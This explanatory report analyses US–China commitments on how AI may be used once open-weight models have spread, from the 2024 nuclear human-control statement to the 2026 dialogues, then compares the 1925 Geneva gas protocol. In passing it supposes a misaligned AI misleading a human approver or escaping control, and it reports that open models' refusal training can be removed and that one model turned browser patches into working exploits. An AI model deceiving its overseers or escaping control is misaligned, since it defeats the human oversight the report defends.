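# US–China commitments on how AI is used, when the models themselves have already spread

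## Why agreements turn to the uses of AI once models have spread

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's (2024) account of their meeting. Biden's national security adviser told reporters at a White House briefing that the United States and China had never made such a statement before. The statement did not require either country to give up an AI model.

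The statement is a use-based commitment, meaning a promise about what a government will not do with AI, or about what a human must decide, regardless of which models exist. Many proposals for governing AI rely instead on capability limits, which are rules on building, holding or releasing systems above some level of ability. The argument for use-based commitments starts from how models spread.

### What happens when a developer publishes a model's weights

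A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has a copy of the list has the model. Training sets these numbers, and software combines them with a user's text to compute a reply. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

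Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send in questions. Developers of open-weight models post the weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and alter them. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew two closed models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, as The Straits Times reported. It could do so because one company held the weights. If an open-weight model's download page were taken down, every existing copy would still work.

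Once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor what people do with it, ban abusive users or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who can edit the weights can often reverse that training easily. Filters that screen questions and answers run outside the model, so someone running it privately can leave them out. When AISI tested two recent Chinese open-weight models on cyberattack tasks, safeguards hardly interfered.

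People also build new models, called derivatives, from the copies they download. Alibaba says its Qwen family of models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and has over 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through July 2026, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times. Even so, a recall would have to reach all those copies, and no one has a list of them.

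### Development, possession, release and use

An agreement about AI can restrict four things, and publication affects each of them differently.

| What the agreement restricts | Example of a rule | Effect on a model whose weights are public | Effect on a model nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | No training of systems above a set level of ability | None: the model exists, and anyone can train it further | Can work while training needs very large computing sites |
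| Possession | No holding of the weights | Binds people who obey the law; nobody can confirm that every copy is gone | Can work while few organisations hold the weights |
| Release | No publishing of the weights | None: it comes too late | Can work until someone publishes a comparable model |
| Use | No AI in a given act, or no given decision without a human | Full: the act still lies ahead | Full |

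Possession is the least clear-cut case. A government can forbid its own agencies to run a model, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists procurement bans among the narrower steps that the United States has taken instead of a general ban. Such rules keep a model out of government offices, but they are worth little as a promise to a rival, because neither government could show the other that nobody in its country has a copy of the model.

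### How far published models trail the best closed ones

The better the published models are, the more capability can no longer be recalled. The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), compares each of the best open-weight models with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. The overall open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

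Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeated a similar exercise for every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. That figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap in general ability has not clearly narrowed.

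Estimates of how far open models lag closed ones in cyberattack skills, which matter more to a negotiator than an overall score, are less settled. AISI found open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). Kimi K3 shows how far an overall score can mislead. By Raschka's general measure, it was only 95 days behind at its release, but the British and American testing institutes found its cyber ability far below that of the leading American models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent against their average of 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.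 Someone drafting a rule against AI-assisted cyberattacks should therefore use the lag in cyber skills rather than the overall lag.

The true gap is probably wider than any of these numbers. Laboratories do not always release their best models, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have trained them to do well on. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

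A model that trails by half a year can still be dangerous. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Hugging Face (2026) also puts China ahead of the United States in both monthly and all-time downloads. The Decoder reported a Stanford analysis in which 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best open American model on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Most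 Chinese laboratories release their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. A purely American rule on release would not cover the strongest open models, so an effective limit needs China's cooperation.

### The argument for restricting use, and where it stops

The reasoning that leads from open weights to use-based commitments runs as follows.

1. No government can recall a model once its weights are public.
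2. Developers have already published capable models, and they publish better ones every few months.
3. A limit on development, possession or release therefore cannot remove a capability that published models already provide.
4. A government can still decide what its own officials and armed forces do with AI, whichever models exist.
5. So two governments that want to prevent harm from capabilities already in circulation have to agree about use.

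The first three steps are sound for the models they describe. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are published, a well-equipped buyer anywhere will be able to do whatever the model can do from now on. But the best closed models are more capable, and unreleased ones are probably more capable still, so a capability limit can still have an effect on those models. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that closed models held the top four places in a widely used ranking in September 2026 and open models held the next four.

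The computing power that AI requires is a second reason not to give up on agreements that limit the models themselves. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and training xAI's Grok 4 about 86 times as much, though its figures for the American models are speculative. Few organisations can pay for that much computation. Running the biggest open models also takes far more memory than any home computer has: Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights eases that bottleneck, since other companies can then host the model on their own machines. A rule aimed at large computing sites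 would then have to cover more of them, but there would still be sites to monitor. The computing barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier models of a year or less before.

Neither government has settled its policy on the next release. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month Xi called for both openness and security and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. As of August, a voluntary White House review of new models for cyber risk reportedly did not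 cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Limiting release could still help, mostly by giving defenders more time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the strongest systems can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. This period now lasts a few months. A joint decision to hold back the most dangerous weights could lengthen it until a developer in a third country published a comparable model.

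Premises 1 to 3 show that use is the only thing left to restrict for capabilities already in circulation. They do not support ignoring the models altogether. The two governments seem to be addressing both models and use. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new US–China dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. Later that month Bessent said that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

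The nuclear statement does not depend on open weights. The United States and China can each build their own models, so both could put AI into nuclear command even if every developer kept its weights private. The case for promises about use would therefore hold between two states that are both good at AI even if no models were public. Open weights extend that case to everyone else, but premise 4 starts to fail there because it covers only people who take a government's orders.

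### Misuse by states, misuse by private users, and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state causes on purpose with an AI system. Use-based commitments fit misuse by states best, because the government that makes the promise also decides whether to keep it. For example, a government that has promised not to attack another country's power grid can keep that promise by not ordering its cyber forces to carry out such an attack with AI.

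A criminal gang running a downloaded model is not bound by any agreement between states. Its government can outlaw an attack, investigate it and help the victims, but cannot guarantee that it will not happen. Two states can therefore usefully promise each other only to take reasonable steps against people on their own territory who seriously harm the other country, a duty that lawyers call due diligence. Open weights make this the fastest-growing of the three problems, because each release makes the same tools available to people outside any agreement.

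Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. A promise not to order harm does not address misalignment, because nobody orders the harm it causes. A rule about who decides is more effective. If a person with the authority, information and time to refuse must approve a launch, a misaligned system cannot launch by itself, although it could still mislead that person. The same rule guards against errors that are neither misuse nor misalignment, such as software mistaking a flock of birds for a missile.

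The 2024 statement is relevant to two of these problems. It concerns how two states run their own nuclear arsenals, and it keeps the final decision to use them away from an AI system that might be misaligned or wrong. It is not relevant to private misuse, because private users have no nuclear arsenals.

### Political commitments and treaties

The two leaders made a political commitment in November 2024, not a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, and the injured state may demand reparation or take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. If one side breaks it, the other can protest, stop keeping its own part of the agreement or trust that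 government less next time, but it has no legal claim.

A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude one. Negotiators who want a purely political commitment should therefore say so in the text and use softer verbs than "shall" and "agree". According to the American account of the 2024 meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed a "need", which is very soft wording.

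Non-binding political commitments have practical advantages over treaties. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which can take years, while a president can make a political commitment in an afternoon. The next president can drop it just as quickly, and Biden had about two months left in office when the leaders met. But countries can leave treaties too, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. And since neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, breaking a treaty between them would in most cases lead to the same protests and retaliation as breaking a political commitment.

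## What the United States and China have agreed about AI use, 2024 to 2026

Most of what the United States and China have agreed about AI appears in readouts, which are accounts of a meeting that each government writes and publishes separately. In the White House readout of the Lima meeting in November 2024, "the two leaders" affirm things about AI together, but President Biden alone raises concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. A statement attributed to one leader records only what that leader said. When a government attributes a statement to both leaders, it is claiming a shared position, and the claim is far more credible if it also appears in the other government's readout.

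### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their officials should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The presidents made no pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, though press reports before the meeting had predicted one. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Staff from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one.

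The two governments issued separate accounts, and both called the exchange constructive. The United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, which include export controls on advanced chips. Neither government named a use of AI that it would give up, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

### Lima, November 2024

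The White House readout of 16 November 2024 has three passages on AI, and only the one on nuclear weapons restricts how it is used. In the passage on AI in general, the leaders "affirmed the need" to address its risks, make it safer and promote its benefits. In the passage on military AI, they "stressed the need" to weigh the risks and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither of these passages rules out any use of AI, since each government can call its own programmes prudent.

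That sentence requires human control over the decision to use the weapons. It does not mention artificial intelligence, so the drafters did not have to define it, and the requirement would apply equally to a launch system built from 1970s electronics. The verb "maintain" implies that humans in both countries already had control, so neither government had to change anything. The sentence does not cover software that detects an incoming attack, suggests targets or advises a president.

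China's foreign ministry, in its own account of the meeting, also reported that both leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American readout contains no commitment on this point to hold another round of AI talks, exchange information about nuclear command or verify compliance. The leaders called for continued use of several existing channels, including diplomatic and military ones, but did not say that any would address this subject.

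#### Why the statement took so long

The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their promise was broader, covering both the decision to use nuclear weapons and actions critical to informing it. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China accepted the narrower version six months later.

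Some causes of the delay were unrelated to AI. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which closed the most natural forum for a nuclear promise. In September it declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. China also has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, and for decades it has asked the other nuclear powers to match its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. It probably saw little reason to make a nuclear promise of Washington's choosing while Washington still refused to match that pledge.

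#### What officials and critics made of it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the statement as a foundation for two nuclear powers to work on longer-term risks. He did not suggest that either country had been about to let a machine make a launch decision.

Critics said the promise required no concession, because no government had announced a plan to let software order a nuclear strike. They also pointed out that the more likely danger comes earlier, when a person with a few minutes to decide relies on a faulty warning or analysis from a machine. Neither country could check whether the other was keeping the promise.

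The promise was easy to make, as critics say, but it can still be useful. Later negotiators can extend the agreed sentence, and an official in either country who opposes automating part of the launch process can cite it. It would be more useful if the two governments built on it, and they had several opportunities to do so at the 2026 meetings.

### Beijing, New York and Washington, May to September 2026

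Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open new talks on AI. Their officials held the first session four months later.

By then, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI and argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. When each side suspects that limits on development are a trick by the other, talks about risks and incidents are much easier to agree on than limits.

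#### The New York session

The session took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Qin, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The two governments had already talked about AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). They had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and hoped to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control.

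The AI talks had thus moved from diplomats to trade officials. In October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Trade officials can arrange a telephone line or an exchange about model testing, but a promise about military use would have to involve other people, because trade officials do not command armed forces.

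#### The Washington texts

After the summit ended on 25 September 2026, each government published a list of results. The AI items in the two lists are similar, but a negotiator would notice the differences.

| Point | White House | China's State Council, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
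| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) uses Chinese wording that matches the State Council's English. It describes a channel for incidents related to 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session due in November.

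"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, published a day later, does not use it. The difference may only be a matter of taste, but the term normally means a system far more capable than any human. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident with an ordinary model could therefore argue that the channel was never meant for such models. Defining the term the same way in both languages would prevent this.

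Neither text limits how anyone uses AI. The nearest thing to a limit was Xi's statement to Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He also said that the two leading AI powers were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Neither idea became an agreed result. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists only the dialogue and the incident channel under AI. In a separate item that does not mention AI, it records that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

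#### How people received the agreement

Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (November). Berkowitz pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents were serious enough to use the channel, or what it would tell the other.

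*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted a person familiar with the Chinese negotiating team, who said time had been very short and the November session would take up specifics. The article proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It proposed that they then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. It warned against leaving the channel as only a verbal arrangement and called for AI to be part of a wider exchange in which more countries have a voice. An American interviewee, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, expected slow progress in Washington and suggested that California go first.

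These proposals would make the talks more useful, but none would prohibit any use of AI. A reporting system would only oblige each government to tell the other about incidents, although regular reporting could later help both see which uses cause the most trouble.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports no session of the dialogue, despite its headline. It reports Bessent as saying that the governments were still setting up the incident channel, more than six weeks after agreeing to it.

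#### Bessent's account of a military agreement

The broadest claim of the whole period came the day after the summit. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. A Reuters report published by bdnews24 carried his words, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

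- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions would treat the same attack differently. If a commander orders a large drone attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the rule about launching operations allows it, because a human launched the attack. The rule about "any military decisions" forbids it unless a human is also involved in choosing the targets. Under the rule about "major military actions", the answer depends on whether one drone strike counts as major. All three versions cover much more than the nuclear decision covered at Lima, but two of them require only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than control because it arguably includes someone who only watches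 a screen.

#### What the Chinese account contains

The official Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm any of the three. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI in Xi's remarks. Xi said that China and the United States should (应当) strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

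Xi's sentence is about all AI, does not mention armed forces, and is his proposal rather than a joint result. The account records one thing that both sides agreed (同意), a plan of action for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but its description of the plan does not mention AI. In the account, Trump expresses a wish to cooperate on farm products, energy and 超级智能, a literal translation of "super intelligence". Xi's sentence uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI, so the Chinese side had still not adopted Trump's name for it.

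The Chinese leader's hope that AI will always remain under human control can fairly be read to exclude AI starting major military operations by itself. Nothing in the Chinese account contradicts Bessent, and the two leaders may well have agreed on this point in conversation. But a general hope about AI does not commit China to a rule on military decisions. Bessent's version should be treated as one government's oral report until Beijing repeats it or the plan of action includes it.

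More than a week after the pledge was reported, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A worldwide agreement seems unlikely to supply a fuller text, at least under the present US administration. On the day of the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A government can oppose global regulation and still make a promise to one rival without contradicting itself, but a promise between two countries depends more on what those two write down.

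In the same interview Bessent complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He did not present the military agreement as a remedy for those attacks. Its rule that a human must be involved would not prevent most of them, because a human already decides to carry them out.

#### Whether the November session took place

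It is not clear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November session. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin still described the session as due that month. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The American text would make that easy, since it promised only an "exchange" by November and did not specify who would attend or what they would produce.

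In Caixin's article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods has a similar focus. Such rules could reduce the danger from future models, but they would govern release and would not expand the list of uses that the two governments have ruled out.

#### The declaration with Russia

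Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a joint declaration that does not mention AI. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on reform of the United Nations, oil products, international courts and nuclear war. The leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

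That last point could easily have included a sentence on human control, which would have brought Russia into the promise China and the United States made at Lima. No one has explained why it was left out; perhaps no one proposed it, or one of the three refused. The new nuclear dialogue gives them another chance to agree on it, and may suit the subject better than an AI dialogue run by trade officials.

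The declaration also helps in judging Bessent's claim. The White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) on the same day as Xinhua. When the governments wanted a text they could all endorse, they produced one within hours, but they did not do so for military AI.

### Which items restrict a use

Most of the items agreed since 2024 only arrange for the two governments to talk.

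| Occasion | Item | Confirmed by both sides? | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views on AI risks | Yes, in separate accounts | Talks only |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both readouts | Restricts a use |
| Lima, November 2024 | "Prudent and responsible" development of military AI | Yes, in both readouts | General aim; rules nothing out |
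| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI | Yes; officials held them in September | Talks only |
| New York, September 2026 | First AI session within the trade negotiations | Yes | Talks only |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue | Yes, under two different names | Talks only |
| Washington, September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Yes, under two different names | Arranges warnings only |
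| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | No; Bessent's account only | Would restrict a use if China confirmed it |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI always under human control | No; Xi's remarks only | General aim; rules nothing out |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Declaration with Russia | Yes, in a joint text | None; it does not mention AI |

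## What earlier bans on the use of weapons achieved

Governments have been promising not to use particular weapons for more than a century, and the results give some idea of how much the Lima sentence can achieve. The most useful case is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and germs in war but for decades left every country free to make and store both. Two states that make promises about how they use AI while the models circulate freely are in much the same position.

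### Why the delegates of 1925 restricted use

States first tried to ban gas weapons at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had one. They promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The delegates accepted this largely because they thought it unimportant, according to Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*. In April 1915 the German army opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches, killing 1,100 unprotected soldiers, according to Asadzade (2024) in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*. Germany could argue that it had complied with the ban because cylinders are not projectiles.

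After the First World War, experts from the main naval powers met in Washington and reported that governments could not supervise research into new gases, and could not restrict manufacture because several war gases had growing peacetime uses (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). They advised banning the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overrode them and obtained a complete ban on use in a treaty of 1922. France refused to ratify the treaty because of its rules on submarines, so it never took effect.

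In May 1925, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the Americans tried again with a proposal to ban exports of poison gas. The other delegates could not separate chemicals for war from chemicals for industry. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them helpless against countries that had one. Nearly everyone agreed that a trade ban was worth little unless states also gave up using gas, so the delegates wrote a separate protocol on use. Poland insisted on adding a ban on germ warfare. The delegates signed the protocol on 17 June, six weeks after the conference opened.

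### What the Protocol requires

The 1925 Geneva Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties accept a ban on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war, along with any similar liquid, material or device, and extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The ban applies however the gas reaches its victims, which closed the gap Germany had used in 1915.

The parties to the Geneva Protocol agree to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this phrase makes the Protocol a contract among its members. If one side in a war breaks it, the other may respond with gas. The Protocol does not protect colonies, rebel groups or countries that have not joined.

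Many governments spelled this out in reservations, formal statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. A list of parties in FAS's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) shows two common ones. The more frequent one frees a state from the Protocol toward any enemy whose armed forces or allies break it. The other limits a state's obligations to fellow parties. Britain, France, the Soviet Union, China and Iraq made both. The United States joined only in 1975 and kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

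These reservations turned a ban on use into a promise not to strike first, according to *Geneva Protocol* by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear, chemical and biological threats. NTI lists both China and the United States among the countries that still have reservations. Chinese and American negotiators are therefore familiar with promises that lapse when the other side breaks them.

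The Geneva Protocol has no inspectors, no procedure for judging complaints and no penalties. In 1925, a government that suspected a breach could respond by protesting or by using gas itself.

### Where the ban failed and where it held

#### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Ethiopia joined the Protocol about two weeks before Italy invaded in October 1935. Italy had been a party since 1928, and neither country appears to have made a reservation. After an Ethiopian counter-offensive in December, Italian aircraft began to drop bombs filled with sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs. Later the aircraft sprayed it from tanks they carried. Many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals, which left their feet exposed to it.

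Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, cite an American intelligence bulletin that put the number of mustard bombs at 4,336, and a Soviet estimate that chemical weapons caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties. They doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate figures. Italy argued that the Geneva Protocol allowed gas in retaliation for war crimes, and accused the Ethiopians of using expanding bullets. It did not officially admit using gas until 1996.

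Foreign doctors and military observers reported the attacks while they were happening, so the League of Nations had evidence. Ethiopia asked for an impartial inquiry, and the great powers opposed it, according to Carnevale's *Proteste inascoltate* (2023). Britain and France still hoped that Italy would side with them against Germany.

#### Japan in China

Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. The Japanese army began making gas in secret in 1929 and used it extensively in China from the 1930s, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. The Allies' war crimes trials in Tokyo touched on the use of gas but held nobody responsible for it.

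Japan's orders on the use of gas varied with the enemy. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to authorise gas for the army in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff expressly forbade them to use it. The high command presumably feared retaliation from Western countries, which had gas of their own, according to a history extracted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan’s Biochemical Warfare* (2005).

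#### Iraq against Iran, 1980–88

Both Iraq and Iran were parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. By Iranian accounts, Iraq's chemical attacks began in January 1981. They escalated in the second half of 1983, and the United Nations sent the first of several investigation teams in March 1984, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. The teams confirmed that the attacks were chemical, but Iraq continued them for four more years. Many governments feared an Iranian victory, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq over the attacks. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of Iraq's own citizens.

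Iran had been unprepared, and its troops remained poorly protected throughout the war. In March 1985 its president, Ali Khamenei, threatened to retaliate in kind. According to NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview*, an Iranian official admitted in 1998 that the country had possessed chemical weapons late in the war. Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, writes that there is no definitive proof that Iran used them.

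#### Europe, 1939–45

The main European powers fought the Second World War without using gas against one another on the battlefield, although several had large stocks. Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases the Allies held. The 1925 Geneva Protocol applied to war between states and did not protect the Jews and other prisoners whom Germany murdered with gas in its camps.

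### Why the main powers held back

Historians and political scientists have offered four main explanations for why countries held back from using gas in the Second World War: fear of retaliation, the low military value of gas, armies' lack of preparation for using it, and moral stigma. Each explanation must also account for the violations of the ban.

| Attacker and possible target | Had both joined the Protocol? | Could the target reply in kind? | Did the attacker use gas? |
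|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No, only China | Hardly | Yes |
| Japan against the United States and Britain, 1941–45 | No, only Britain | Yes | Not on any scale |
| Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No, neither | Hardly, by 1945 | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Yes | Not for the first years | Yes |

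Whether a country had joined the Protocol predicts very little about whether it used gas. Italy and Iraq used gas after joining, while the United States refrained even though it had not joined.

Fear of retaliation fits every case but the American war against Japan. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate, and gas would have been effective against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands. Price and Tannenwald add other wars in which an army refrained from using gas although its enemy had none, including Korea, Vietnam and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria. Vietnam and Algeria are weaker examples, because American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the historian Christophe Lafaye has documented French troops' use of toxic gas in Algerian caves. But Korea and the Pacific are still hard to explain by fear of retaliation alone.

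Price and Tannenwald also ask why leaders should have feared gas more than other terrible weapons. Britain and Germany both expected retaliation for bombing cities, and bombed them anyway. Fear of retaliation could prevent gas attacks but not bombing only if leaders already regarded gas as a separate kind of weapon.

Low military value does not explain in general why states held back from using gas, because mustard gas helped Italy turn the war in Ethiopia and Iraq used gas regularly in its operations. The explanation is more convincing for Europe, where soldiers had masks. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his planners to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised that gas would not be decisive and would bring retaliation. Churchill gave up, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

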